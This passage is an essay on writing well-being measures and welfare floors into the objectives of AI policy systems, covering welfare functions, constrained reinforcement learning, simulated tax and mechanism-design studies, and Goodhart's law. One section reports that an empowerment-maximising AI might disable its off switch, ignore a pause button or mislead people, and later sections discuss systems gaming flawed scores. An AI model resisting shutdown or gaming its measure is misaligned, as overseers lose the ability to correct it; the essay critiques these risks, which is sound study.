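The engineering association IEEE published a standard specifically for AI systems, IEEE 7010-2020. It is a recommended practice, which gives guidance on a process and sets no score that a system must reach. *Enhanced well-being assessment as basis for the practical implementation* (Havrda and Rakova, 2020) describes the process. A developer first works out whom the system might affect and how, with the help of users and other stakeholders. The developer then builds a dashboard of well-being indicators, plans and collects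 the data, and uses the results to improve the system. The developer repeats this process throughout the system's life because the initial list of effects will be incomplete.

Their invented example is a company that makes an AI assistant to help parents teach and entertain young children. The company hopes to help disadvantaged families most, but the assistant might also reduce the time parents spend with their children. The company would miss this if it measured only how much the children learned. It is more likely to include the time families spend together on the dashboard if it involves parents, nurseries and local government before the launch.

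Dashboards avoid the false precision of a single number, but they don't show whether well-being has improved overall when indicators conflict. For example, British emissions per head fell by 8.6 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2025, a welcome change, but trust in government was also falling. A reader can accept both facts without weighing them against each other, but an AI system choosing between two policies has to trade them off. If nobody has told it how, the trade-off will depend on unintended features of its design.

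Another problem is that well-being changes slowly while developers adjust AI systems quickly, as van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2024) point out in *Positive AI*. A video site might change its recommendations many times before an annual survey showed that users had become lonelier, and by then it would be hard to tell which change was responsible. They also say that significant questions remain about whether existing frameworks, including IEEE 7010, are sufficient.

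### The 2026 proposal for flourishing metrics

In August 2026, two Harvard researchers and a co-author at the consultancy WTW proposed a measure intended to deal with both problems. In *Optimising for Flourishing*, Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026) divide well-being into six dimensions: physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual (which includes non-religious meaning and purpose) and planetary. They would combine surveys with data that organisations already collect, such as sickness absence, to get results faster. They acknowledge that such data can be ambiguous, because sick leave may rise when people's health gets worse or when their employer makes it easier to take.

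A weighted sum of the six dimensions gives a total, F. From this they calculate a "Return on Flourishing", which is the change in flourishing divided by the resources spent on it:

RoF = ΔF / C

Approval would require more than a positive return. No important dimension could fall below an agreed threshold, and no affected group could suffer an unacceptable loss. The result would also have to hold under different weights and assumptions, and the system would have to do at least as well as the feasible alternatives. These conditions address Ruan and colleagues' main criticism of the WELLBY, that a single rating of life satisfaction can hide a decline in one part of life.

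They illustrate the conditions with an imaginary firm that introduces AI into about 2,000 jobs. Output rises by 15 per cent and errors fall by 12 per cent, but workers report less autonomy, less financial security and less meaning in their work. By the standards of an ordinary business case, this would be a success. Under their rules the firm would have to redesign the jobs, for example by guaranteeing retraining, and test again before going further.

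There is no evidence yet that the method works. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that the firm and its results are hypothetical, that nobody has calibrated the weights, and that there has been no field trial. The research they draw on supports only parts of the idea. International surveys suggest that people in very different cultures value similar things. A benchmark has scored 28 AI models on flourishing, but it rates the models' answers and doesn't measure their effects on people's lives. More usefully, they cite a 2026 experiment in which people who spent three weeks with a more flattering chatbot became less satisfied with their in-person social contact. This suggests that AI can measurably affect relationships, which is some reason to track relationships separately.

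Ranking projects by RoF would also tend to favour small, cheap ones, a weakness that a trial wouldn't fix. A £1 million project that produces 10 units of flourishing has a higher return than a £10 million project that produces 80, though the larger project does eight times as much good. An organisation that uses the ratio should therefore look at the total gain as well. The safeguards are the more promising part of the proposal, and an organisation could adopt them without the ratio.

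### Adding well-being up across people

Even with a perfect measure of each person's well-being, a decision-maker needs a social welfare function to judge which policy is better overall. This function is a rule that combines the well-being of many people into one ranking of outcomes. Kasy writes it as F(V₁, …, Vₙ), where V₁ is the first person's well-being, V₂ is the second person's, and so on.

Suppose three groups of equal size live in a city, and an AI system has to choose between two ways of dividing the housing budget. Policy P would leave the groups with average life satisfaction of 8, 7 and 3. Policy Q would leave them with 6.2, 6 and 5.2.

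| Rule | Policy P | Policy Q | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 6.0 | 5.8 | P |
| Worst-off group | 3 | 5.2 | Q |
| Geometric mean | 5.52 | 5.78 | Q |

The mean counts a point as worth the same to anyone. In a move from Q to P, the first two groups gain 2.8 points between them and the third loses 2.2, so P has the higher mean. WELLBYs work the same way, because the Treasury's price per point is constant: 0.3 points for 2,000 people has the same value as 3 points for 200 people. A supporter of the mean can reply that it favours the poor in practice, because helping them usually raises satisfaction more per pound, but it does not favour them in this example.

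Judging by the worst-off group avoids sacrificing the third group, but it gives no weight to anyone else. It would rule out a policy that gave the other two groups scores of 10 but lowered the third group's score from 5.2 to 5.1. The philosopher John Rawls defended a similar rule, but he applied it to resources such as income, rights and opportunities rather than to satisfaction.

The geometric mean is a compromise. Equal percentage changes count equally, so under policy P a small gain for the group at 3 counts about 2.7 times as much as the same gain for the group at 8. But the geometric mean depends on where the scale starts. If the survey had run from 10 to 20 instead of 0 to 10, policy P would score 18, 17 and 13, and policy Q would score 16.2, 16 and 15.2. P would then have the higher geometric mean, 15.84 to 15.79, though nobody's life had changed. The other two rules would give the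 same answers as before. Using the geometric mean for life satisfaction therefore assumes that 0 marks a real zero of well-being, which a survey question can't guarantee.

All three rules treat each group as if everyone in it had the group's average score. A group with a score of 6 could include people at 1, so the result also depends on how an office draws the groups.

For small changes, Kasy describes a social welfare function by the weight it gives to an extra unit of each person's well-being. An observer can work backwards from a decision to the weights that would justify it, and Kasy suggests reading these weights as a measure of who has power. In the example, let a point for the third group count w times as much as a point for the others. Policy Q is then better when 2.2w is greater than 2.8, which means w is above about 1.27. A system that keeps choosing policies like P therefore gives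 the third group's well-being less than about 1.27 times the weight of anyone else's. An auditor could calculate this from the system's decisions, even if its operator claimed to put the worst-off first.

### What Arrow and Sen do and do not rule out

People sometimes cite a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow as proof that no such rule can be fair. In 1951 Arrow considered rules that start from nothing except each person's ranking of the options. He asked for a rule that meets four conditions:

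1. It produces a consistent social ranking whatever rankings people have, so that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C.
2. If everybody prefers A to B, it puts A above B.
3. Its order for A and B depends only on how people rank those two, and not on what they think of C.
4. There is no dictator whose strict preferences it always follows.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all four conditions when there are at least three options. Majority voting, for example, fails the first. Suppose one group ranks three policies A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three groups prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the majority's preferences form a cycle.

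The theorem applies to any procedure that uses only rankings, including one carried out by an AI system with perfect knowledge of everyone's preferences, however much computing power it has. It does not apply to the mean, the worst-off rule or the geometric mean, because these use more information than rankings. In the housing example, rankings show that two groups prefer P and one prefers Q, but not that the second group would lose one point under Q while the third would gain 2.2.

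Sen showed in 1970 that Arrow's result still holds if a decision-maker knows how strongly each person feels but can't compare one person's feelings with another's. Being able to compare people does help, and different rules need different comparisons. The worst-off rule requires her to know who is worse off, while the mean requires her to know whether one person's gain is bigger than another's loss, but not who is better off overall.

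These comparisons can also be rough. Suppose researchers are confident only that each of the third group's points is worth between 1.5 and 3 times as much as one of the others', perhaps because its members use the survey scale differently. Policy Q then has the larger total throughout that range, since it does so whenever the ratio is above 1.27. If the range were 0.8 to 2, the evidence would not show which policy has the larger total, and it would be better to say so than to calculate an average to two decimal places.

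Sen's work therefore makes it possible to add up well-being across people, but it doesn't show that the answers to any particular survey can be added up this way. Arrow's and Sen's results also don't determine which rule is right. Two people could agree on every fact about the city and still disagree about its housing budget because one prefers the mean and the other prefers the worst-off rule.

### Who should choose the measure

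Kasy thinks the people affected should choose. He argues that an AI system maximises a single measurable objective, while people want different things, so nearly everything the system does creates winners and losers. Which losses are acceptable is a political question, and a company that has to maximise profit can't be relied on to answer it in the public interest, however ethical its engineers are. He concludes that people need democratic control over the objectives of AI systems, and over the data and computers used to pursue them, in workplaces and other institutions as well as through national elections. A welfare floor alone would not satisfy him, because he considers rules that prevent only the worst harms too weak.

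His argument against leaving the choice to developers is strong, but democratic choice also has problems. If the three groups in the city voted in their own interest, policy P would win by two to one, and the group at 3 would lose. The same majority could also vote to make the mean the official measure. Children and future generations have no vote, and a government facing an election may prefer whichever measure has recently risen.

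Independent statisticians have less reason to favour a flattering number, and they know which questions people understand and how large a sample must be. The ONS paused its quarterly emissions estimates to put the quality of its statistics ahead of their quantity, even though emissions were one of its seven headline measures. A minister might have kept publishing the estimates to show progress. But the pause also shows a drawback of leaving the choice to statisticians, since a technical decision about resources interrupted the only environmental measure in the set.

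Expertise doesn't qualify anyone to decide how much the worst-off should count. Treasury officials set one price for every point of life satisfaction because they wanted a method that was transparent and easy to apply, but they also made a moral choice that most voters have never heard of. The UN has kept the technical work separate from the moral choice, at least formally. Its experts proposed the 31 indicators, and member states questioned them in New York on 22 June 2026, according to the United Nations. A week later, governments began discussing the scope of the negotiations to follow.

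A city could divide the work in a similar way. After hearing from claimants as well as taxpayers, the elected council would decide whose well-being counts, which parts of life matter and how much extra weight the worst-off should get. Statisticians outside the council's control would choose the questions and the sample, and publish the results with their margins of error. The vendor and the benefits office could comment on these decisions but not make them. The council should also commit to its rule before anyone calculates how the policies score. Otherwise, in the housing example, an official who already has the figures could get policy P by choosing the mean or policy Q by choosing to protect the worst-off, and present either choice as a matter of principle.

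## Writing the measure into the system's instructions as a constraint

Once a council has chosen a measure and a rule, someone has to turn them into instructions that an AI system can follow. In the housing example, policy P left three groups of equal size with average life satisfaction of 8, 7 and 3, and policy Q left them with 6.2, 6 and 5.2. Suppose the city also expects economic output of 120 under P and 110 under Q. The council could tell the system to maximize well-being, or to maximize output while keeping well-being above a floor.

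### Maximising welfare and respecting a floor

These two instructions can lead to different decisions. Suppose a third policy, R, raises the worst-off group's score from 5.2 to 5.3 but cuts output to 60. A system that maximises the worst-off group's score picks R, giving up 50 units of output for a tenth of a point. A system that maximises output, with a floor of 5 for every group, picks Q.

The floor has the opposite weakness. If a fourth policy produced 111 units and left all three groups at exactly 5, the system would choose it over Q, even though the first group would lose more than a point for one extra unit of output. The council could prevent this by adding a second floor, such as a mean of at least 5.5.

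In symbols, let Y(x) be output under policy x, W₁(x), W₂(x) and W₃(x) the three groups' scores, and f the floor. The system's instruction is then to

maximise Y(x) subject to W₁(x) ≥ f, W₂(x) ≥ f and W₃(x) ≥ f.

With only P and Q available, the choice depends entirely on which floor the council writes.

| Floor | Does P meet it? | Does Q meet it? | Choice | Output given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
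| Mean of at least 5.5 | Yes | Yes | P | 0 |
| At least 5 for each group | No | Yes | Q | 10 |
| At least 5.5 for each group | No | No | None | – |

A floor on the mean does nothing here for the group at 3, because the other two groups' high scores make up for it.

### The price of a floor

The 10 units in the table are what the city gives up by keeping the second floor, its promise to the third group. With two policies, this loss changes in jumps. The city loses nothing with any floor up to 3, and loses 10 units with any floor above that until it reaches 5.2, where Q fails too. A council that had settled on a floor of 4 could therefore raise it to 5 with no further loss.

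The output lost to meet the floor changes more smoothly if the city can mix the policies, for example by running Q in some districts and P in the rest. Let q be the share of Q, and suppose that output and scores change in proportion to q. Output is then 120 − 10q and the third group's score is 3 + 2.2q. To reach a floor of 5, the city needs q to be about 0.91, which leaves output of about 110.9.

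Economists usually solve such problems with a Lagrangian, a formula that turns the limit into a charge:

L(q, λ) = 120 − 10q + λ(3 + 2.2q − 5)

The last bracket is the amount by which the third group exceeds the floor, and is negative if the group falls short. The multiplier λ is the penalty for each point of shortfall. Moving the whole city from P to Q reduces output by 10 units and the penalty by 2.2λ, so the two balance when λ is 10/2.2, or about 4.5. At that value, raising the floor from 5 to 5.1 would reduce output by about 0.45 units. The other two groups are comfortably above 5, so their multipliers are zero, and lowering the floor for them would not increase output.

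A council should want to know this number because it shows, before anyone complains, how much the city gives up to keep the promise. It doesn't show whether the promise is worth keeping. A high number may mean that the floor is set too high, or that the third group is poor because the city's output depends on neglecting it.

### How a learning system finds the answer

In a real city nobody can write down the formula for output, so the system has to learn by trial and error. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward and gradually favours the actions that earned more. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a second number and a limit on it, here the third group's score and its floor. A common method alternates between improving the policy with λ fixed and adjusting λ, which goes up if the policy fell short of the floor and down if it exceeded the floor.

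Suppose the system can only pick P or Q in each round, and that after each round λ rises by the size of any shortfall or falls by the size of any surplus. The system starts with λ at zero and picks P, which leaves the third group 2 points short. After three such rounds λ has reached 6, the charge outweighs the extra output, and the system switches to Q. The group is now 0.2 above the floor, so λ falls by 0.2 a round until the system switches back to P. From then on it repeats a cycle of ten rounds of Q and one of P.

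The third group averages exactly 5 over each cycle, so the system has met the constraint, which most of these methods define as an average over time. But if a round is a year, the group spends one year in eleven at 3, and the better years do little to help a family that loses its home in that year. The council should therefore state whether the floor applies to an average or to every period, and someone should check the finished policy against that wording.

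The system in the example also breaks the floor while it is learning. Developers can avoid experimenting on tenants by training the system in a simulation first, but its good behaviour then depends on how closely the simulated tenants resemble real ones.

### When no policy meets the floor

Neither P nor Q meets a floor of 5.5 for each group, and the learning method has no way to report this. Under Q the third group is always 0.3 short, so λ rises every round without limit, and the system keeps choosing Q however much output is lost. In effect, the council's instruction has become one to help the third group regardless of the loss in output. Other software might stop with an error message, and the rents would go unpaid.

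The council itself should choose the fallback for when no policy can meet the floor. It could tell the system to pick the policy with the smallest shortfall, to leave the existing policy in place, or to hand the decision to an official. For housing, picking the smallest shortfall seems best as a temporary measure, provided the system reports the failure at once. The council would also learn from the failure that it can't keep its promise within its budget.

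Infeasible floors become more common once the council allows for uncertainty. Q's lowest score of 5.2 is a survey estimate. If its standard error is 0.3 and the errors follow a normal distribution, the chance that the true score is at least 5 is about 75 per cent. Q therefore fails if the council wants to be 95 per cent sure. It would pass with an estimate of about 5.5, or with the same estimate from roughly six times as many survey answers.

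Suppose the system could instead continue unless the council was 95 per cent sure that a group was below 5. Even a policy with an estimated score of 4.6 would then pass. This rule gives the benefit of the doubt to the operator, while the first rule gives it to tenants, although both sound equally scientific in a contract. The first rule also gets harder to satisfy as the number of groups grows. If ten groups each have a 95 per cent chance of being above the floor, and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are above it is only about 60 per cent.

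### Baselines, lags and emergencies

A floor can be set at a fixed level or relative to a baseline, such as last year's score. Suppose the third group was at 4.8 before the system arrived. A fixed floor of 5 would require the system to improve the group's lives, while a rule against making anyone worse off would let it leave them at 4.8 indefinitely. A moving baseline can also let small losses accumulate. If the rule tolerates a fall of 0.1 a year to allow for noise, and each year's score becomes the next year's baseline, the group's score can fall by one point in ten years without a breach.

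Scores also change for reasons that have nothing to do with the system. If a factory closes and the third group falls from 5.2 to 4.8, the operator will say, perhaps rightly, that the housing system did no harm. The city can separate the system's effect from the closure's by having officials decide a random tenth of cases the old way and comparing the results. A group can also fall below the floor because of the combined effect of several systems. Two systems that each lower its score by 0.15 would both pass alone, but together they would take it from 5.2 to 4.9. The city therefore needs to set one floor for the group and decide how much of the margin above it each system may use. Tenants need help whatever the cause, so the city should act on a breach even while the cause is still disputed.

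Time lags matter because output often responds faster than well-being. If a system makes 10,000 decisions a month under a new policy and the survey takes nine months to reveal a harm, it will have made 90,000 decisions under that policy by then. Limiting the policy to a tenth of cases until the first results arrive would cut that to 9,000. The city can also watch earlier signs, such as rent arrears and eviction notices, though these are only proxies for well-being.

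In an emergency such as a flood, there may be no way to allocate housing that keeps every group above 5, and a system that searched for one could delay everybody's shelter. The instructions should therefore allow an exception, but neither the system nor its operator should be able to declare it. A mayor might suspend the floor for 30 days, and extending the suspension would require a council vote. A lower floor, perhaps 4, would still apply. The exception needs an expiry date because exceptions without one tend to become the normal rule.

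### The AI Economist

The best-known experiments on AI-designed economic policy made welfare the objective and did not set a floor for it. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) describes one that began at the software company Salesforce. In its small simulated world, four or ten workers gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses for money. The workers differ in skill, so the good builders learn to buy materials and the others learn to sell them. An AI planner sets income tax rates at the start of each of ten tax years, and everyone gets an equal share of the revenue.

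Each worker learns to find the best trade-off between its after-tax income and its effort, while the planner learns to set taxes that raise social welfare. Training them together is difficult because every change in the tax rates changes what the workers should do. The workers first practised under random taxes, so that they already responded sensibly when the planner started learning.

Zheng and colleagues compared the planner's taxes with no taxes, with a version of the American federal tax, and with a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which calculates the best rates from the distribution of incomes and how strongly people respond to tax. In a very simple economy, where the formula ought to be right, the planner arrived at nearly the same rates. In the more complex economy with four workers, it beat the formula by 8 per cent on a weighted average of the workers' well-being, and by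 12 per cent on equality multiplied by productivity. With ten workers, the gains were 2 and 8.6 per cent. In the first version of the study, *The AI Economist* (2020), the planner's taxes raised equality by 47 per cent and lowered productivity by 11 per cent compared with no taxes.

Multiplying equality by productivity gives a score that can rise even when the poorest worker loses income. Suppose three workers' incomes change from 10, 20 and 70 coins to 8, 30 and 62. The score goes up because total income is still 100 and equality has risen, but the poorest worker has lost a fifth of his income. A minimum income of 10 coins per worker would have ruled this out.

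The planner's policy was also hard to justify. In one setting it put the highest marginal rates on middle incomes, with lower rates above and below, and the researchers wrote that they could give no intuitive explanation of its tax schedules. A finance minister who adopted them would have to tell parliament that middle earners face the highest marginal rates because that schedule scored higher in a simulation. High earners in the simulation also learned to shift income between years to pay less tax. The planner still beat the other systems, which is encouraging, but human taxpayers have accountants and many more options than the simulated workers had.

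Zheng and colleagues said their results were not ready for use as real policy. A follow-up, *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), applied the method to a model of the Covid-19 pandemic, trading off deaths against unemployment. It also declined to endorse its policies for actual policymaking.

Later researchers replaced the simple workers with language models. In *LLM Economist*, Karten, Li and colleagues (2025) simulated 100 workers with incomes and biographies drawn from American census data, including a 32-year-old entrepreneur who feels that higher taxes punish success. A language model also played the planner. It reached about 90 per cent of the best attainable welfare when it waited 128 steps between tax changes, but only 62 per cent when it waited 8, because the workers did not have time to adjust. This is some evidence for the point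 about lags, since a planner that reacts too early learns from behaviour that hasn't settled.

The comparison with older methods is less clear. Karten and colleagues claim an improvement over the Saez formula in their abstract, but only similar welfare in their list of contributions. In some of their simulations, a language model rates whether each worker is satisfied, so part of the measured welfare is one model's estimate of how such a person would feel.

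### Democratic AI

Researchers at DeepMind avoided choosing a welfare formula by letting people vote. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022), people played an investment game in groups of four for real money. In each round, one player received 10 coins and the others received between 2 and 10 each. All four could keep their coins or put them in a common fund, which grew by 60 per cent before being divided according to a set of rules.

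The researchers trained neural networks to imitate how people played and voted, and then trained an AI system to design rules that these virtual players would vote for. New groups of people then played under the AI system's rules and a rival set, and voted on which to use for a last, paid game. The AI system's rules won 66.2 per cent of the votes against rules that gave every player an equal share, and 60.8 per cent against rules that returned each player's own contribution with its growth.

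The strongest competing rule paid players according to the fraction of their coins they had contributed, so a poor player who gave 2 coins out of 2 counted as more generous than a rich one who gave 5 out of 10. The AI system won 54.5 per cent of the vote against it overall. When starting wealth was most unequal, it won 47.4 per cent, which was not reliably different from an even split. The AI system's rules were similar, except that players who contributed less than about half of their coins got almost nothing back.

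Another version of the system was trained on virtual players who pursued only their own gain. When starting wealth was unequal, it neglected the rich player and paid mainly the other three, who were a majority of the group. When real people played, the rich players stopped contributing and everybody ended up with less. 57.2 per cent of participants preferred the version trained on human behaviour. A system designed to win majority support can therefore fail that majority if its model of people is wrong.

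A system designed to win votes protects minorities less well than one constrained by a welfare floor. In this game the disadvantaged players outnumbered the rich one, so winning votes meant helping them. In the three-group city, it would mean choosing P at the third group's expense. The preprint *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022) acknowledges the danger of a "tyranny of the majority" and suggests changing the system's objective to protect minorities, much as laws do. It also reports that players preferred the AI system's rules to the decisions of trained human referees, by 63.3 per cent to 36.7, but says that this does not support "AI government". Elected people would still decide which policies to adopt. The evidence comes from short games between British and American volunteers recruited online, and could hardly support a stronger conclusion.

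A follow-up paper, *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2024), replaced votes with a welfare objective, the total money players took home. Four players drew on a shared pool and could return part of what they received, and the part they returned then grew. If the planner always gave equal shares, players tended to keep the money and the pool ran out. If it paid them in proportion to what they had returned, some fell into poverty and never recovered.

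The AI planner produced about 150 per cent more for the players than the best of these simpler rules, and with less inequality than the proportional one. It shared more equally when the pool was full, and it often gave uncooperative players nothing for a short time before letting them back in. A minimum payment in every round would have ruled out these exclusions, and the pool might then have collapsed. A minimum total for each player over the whole game could have allowed them. Missing a few weeks' rent money does harm that missing a few rounds of coins in a game does not, so a housing office would need the stricter floor even if it made cooperation harder to sustain.

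Koster and colleagues also studied the planner's behaviour and wrote a simple rule that copied it. The rule worked about as well as the planner, and players liked it more. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) also trains a planner, on simulated networks, and then reduces its policy to rules that a person can read. This may be the most useful result for accountability, because a city could use AI to discover a policy and debate the readable version without ever letting the planner make a decision.

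All of these results depend on the simulations. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, observes that conclusions from such models can be no more reliable than the models' fit to real data. That fit was very good for a four-player game with known rules, but nobody has a model of a city that fits comparably well.

### An objective built on human power

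A system could also try to preserve people's capabilities, in Sen's sense, instead of their satisfaction. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, take this approach. Their system doesn't try to find out what anyone wants. It considers a wide range of goals a person might have, estimates her chance of reaching each one if she tried, and adds them up:

power = log₂(C₁² + C₂² + … + Cₙ²)

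Here C₁ is her chance of reaching the first goal, discounted for delay, and so on. A person who can choose between two certain outcomes has log₂(1 + 1), or 1 bit of power. If she can choose only between two coin tosses, she can reach each of four outcomes with a chance of one half, so the squares add up to 1 and she has log₂(1), or 0 bits. Squaring the chances rewards the system for making people's options reliable. The estimate also allows for human error, so the system has reason to offer no more options than a person can handle and to ask for confirmation before it does something irreversible.

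Heitzig and Potham combine people's power using a formula that gives much more weight to those with little. With one setting, no increase in one other person's power can make up for taking away somebody's last choice between two options. This is close to a floor, but the protection weakens as the population grows. With the same setting, taking the last choice from one person counts as an improvement if two others go from 1 bit of power to 3. The city could choose a stronger setting, but to protect one resident against gains to 99,999 others, it would need to set a parameter whose minimum is 1 to about 17, whereas a floor gives this protection however many people live there.

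So far the evidence is mostly mathematical. An earlier version, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), includes a test in a tiny grid world where a locked door keeps a person from part of the map. In all five training runs, the simulated robot fetched the key, opened the door and stepped out of the way without being told where the person wanted to go. The test had only one person, so it couldn't show how the system would handle a conflict between people.

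Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that a system built on their measure could have incentives people don't want. Because the system makes people more powerful, it has a reason to protect itself, so in their analysis it will usually disable a button that would destroy it. It will usually leave a pause button working, but not if it considers its help too valuable to interrupt. It might mislead people about one another if false beliefs led them to cooperate better. It could also gain power faster than people do, for example by making discoveries that only it can understand. Heitzig and Potham are unsure whether these effects are undesirable, since each occurs only when it increases human power by their measure.

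That defence is weak when applied to the off switch. The system estimates its own usefulness, and if it overestimated, people would lose the means of correcting it. A council that has tested whether it can manage without a system should not accept one that may refuse to be switched off.

Heitzig and Potham say a system could instead treat the measure as a constraint, for instance by never letting human power fall below its starting level, though they warn that this may be impossible to satisfy. A constraint alone does not solve the off-switch problem. Suppose people's power is 10 bits with the system's help and 8 without it. A floor of 10 gives the system a reason to resist being switched off, because that would breach the floor. Setting the floor at 8 removes that reason, since people would still have 8 bits without the system. The same applies to a floor on life satisfaction. The instructions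 should state that keeping the third group above 5 is never a reason for the system to stay on, and that the council will deal with the consequences of stopping it.

### Well-being duties on human governments

Legislators have already tried to bind human governments to well-being, but in much looser wording. The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 sets seven goals, including a healthier Wales and a more equal one. Public bodies must set objectives that contribute to these goals and take all reasonable steps to meet those objectives. A Future Generations Commissioner can review what they do and make recommendations, but cannot overrule them. A body that rejects a recommendation must publish its reasons.

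People most often credit the Act with the cancellation of a motorway around Newport. In June 2019 the First Minister, Mark Drakeford, rejected the road, which would have cost more than £1 billion, although the public inquiry's inspector had recommended it. The Commissioner had campaigned against the scheme, but Drakeford cited the cost as well as the environmental damage, so he might have cancelled it without the Act. In the same year, a High Court judge refused to let opponents of a school closure use the Act against their council, because she thought it set general aspirations and gave individuals nothing to enforce. The Act has clearly changed what Welsh officials have to discuss and write down, but its effect on how well people live is much harder to identify.

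In 2019 New Zealand's government presented a "wellbeing budget" that included NZ$1.9 billion for mental health. A 2020 amendment to the Public Finance Act then required governments to state the well-being objectives behind each budget, and the Treasury to report on the country's well-being at least every four years. The Treasury published the first report in 2022. The law can't have caused the mental health spending, which came before it, and a government that wanted to spend differently could comply by choosing different objectives. After the 2023 election a new coalition dropped the "wellbeing budget" label, and in 2025 it introduced a bill to remove well-being from the stated purpose of local councils.

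Neither country set a floor, for good reason. A minister can explain to parliament why a step was reasonable in unforeseen circumstances, and a fixed number would have removed that judgement. But an AI system that maximises output will treat "all reasonable steps" as no limit unless somebody translates the phrase into something the system can calculate. The Welsh duty to give reasons would still be useful for the people who translate it. A council that sets the floor at 5 could be required to publish why it did not choose 4 or 6, how much output it expects to give up, and what its system will do when no policy reaches 5.

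## Testing whether the system meets the measure without helping people

A council that sets a floor of 5 for each group can observe well-being only through a survey score, and its system may learn to raise the score while tenants' lives stay the same. The economist Charles Goodhart described the general problem in 1975, writing about monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone uses them for control. In the same decade the psychologist Donald Campbell warned that using a social indicator to make decisions tends to corrupt both the indicator and the activity it monitors.

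### Four ways a measure can fail

People use Goodhart's law to describe several different failures, and a test for one may miss the others. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four.

The regressional variant comes from measurement error. A system that picks the highest-scoring of many policies is selecting partly for luck. Suppose the policies' true effects and the survey's errors both follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. On average, half of a policy's measured advantage is then luck, so a policy that scores 0.4 points above average is probably about 0.2 points better. Manheim and Garrabrant call this variant unavoidable, while *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes it as seemingly the easiest to beat, because a statistician can discount the score. Discounting corrects the estimate but can't show which policies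 scored well by luck.

The extremal variant occurs when a system pushes a measure beyond the range anyone has studied. Suppose older tenants who get three home visits a week are happier than those who get one. A system that assumes each extra visit adds the same amount of happiness might schedule thirty a week, which would bother tenants so much that they stop answering the door.

In the causal variant, the system changes something that is correlated with well-being but doesn't cause it. Tenants in arrears are often unhappy, partly because losing a job causes both problems. If the system takes rent directly from benefit payments, the arrears disappear, but the tenants are still out of work and have less money for food. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example from language model training. If longer answers tend to be better because they contain more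 information, a system rewarded for length may produce longer answers that are no better.

In the adversarial variant, someone with different goals exploits the measure. A vendor that gets a bonus when the third group scores above 5 might send the questionnaire the day after a rent rebate arrives. If the contract pays for each tenant whose score the vendor raises above 5, the vendor can also profit by first letting some tenants' scores fall below 5.

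A larger sample reduces the first problem but doesn't help if a vendor chooses the survey date. Results from one version of a system may also not apply to the next. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* warned that its findings might not hold once models could manipulate the measure, which the models in its experiments could not do. Kolt cites a 2022 finding by Alexander Pan and colleagues that more capable systems often scored higher on a flawed measure and lower on the real goal.

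### What happens to the things a measure leaves out

Even an accurate score can do harm if it covers only some of what people value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove this in a model with four main assumptions:

1. People value several things, and more of any of them is better.
2. The system's score includes only some of these things.
3. Resources are limited, and having more of one thing always uses some of them up.
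4. The system keeps raising its score as far as it can.

Suppose a policy leaves something outside the score above its lowest possible level. The system could reduce that thing slightly and use the freed resources to increase something in the score. It will therefore settle on a policy only when everything outside the score has reached its minimum.

Their example is a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but they include only the first two in the score. The overall value is the sum of all four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The table adds an illustrative starting point and assumes that none of the four can fall below zero.

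| Stage | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Community well-being | System's score | Overall value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The score rises throughout, but overall value rises at first and then falls below where it started. A pilot project that ended before the decline would have looked like a complete success.

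The loss in this example is limited because diversity and community well-being cannot fall below zero. In the general result, the system will eventually push overall value below any given level if one of the neglected things can get bad enough and if moving the world too far in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. The second condition holds, for example, if people care less and less about each further increase in any one thing, relative to the resources it takes.

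The third assumption is the easiest to dispute. If warmer homes make children healthier, a city can improve health by improving heating, without taking resources from health. The model also doesn't show how quickly the harm arrives, so a system with other limits on it may never cause that harm. The result is a strong reason not to leave a system optimising unattended, but it is of limited use for predicting what a particular system will do.

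Life satisfaction surveys miss losses that people have got used to and the interests of anyone outside the survey, even though respondents can take everything they care about into account when they answer. A system that maximises output subject to a floor on satisfaction can therefore impose such losses, and harm people outside the survey, while still meeting the floor.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that two remedies work under further assumptions. In one, the system keeps everything outside the score at its present level, so any gain in the score is a real gain. This is difficult in practice because nobody can list everything that matters.

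The other remedy is for people to revise the score regularly. This fails if the system can waste resources, because it could destroy much of something valuable for a tiny gain before anyone reacted. If it doesn't waste them, people can improve the outcome by scoring whatever currently adds the most value for the resources it uses. In the example, revenue and engagement quality are the right things to score at the start, but not after the midpoint. Combining the two remedies can reach the best outcome.

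Revising the score works only if people do it often relative to how fast the system changes the world, and if the system doesn't obstruct them. For example, a council whose survey takes nine months to reveal a harm can't safely supervise a system that changes its policy every night.

### When chasing the score does no harm

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that the damage from optimizing a measure depends on how often the measure makes very large errors. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) extends this to errors that are related to the goal. It writes the score as M = G + ξ, where G is the real goal and ξ is the error, and examines how the average G among options that score above a threshold changes as the threshold rises.

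| Outcome | What happens to the real goal |
|---|---|
| No Goodhart effect | It reaches its maximum, and the score remains informative |
| Benign | It reaches its maximum, though the score becomes less informative |
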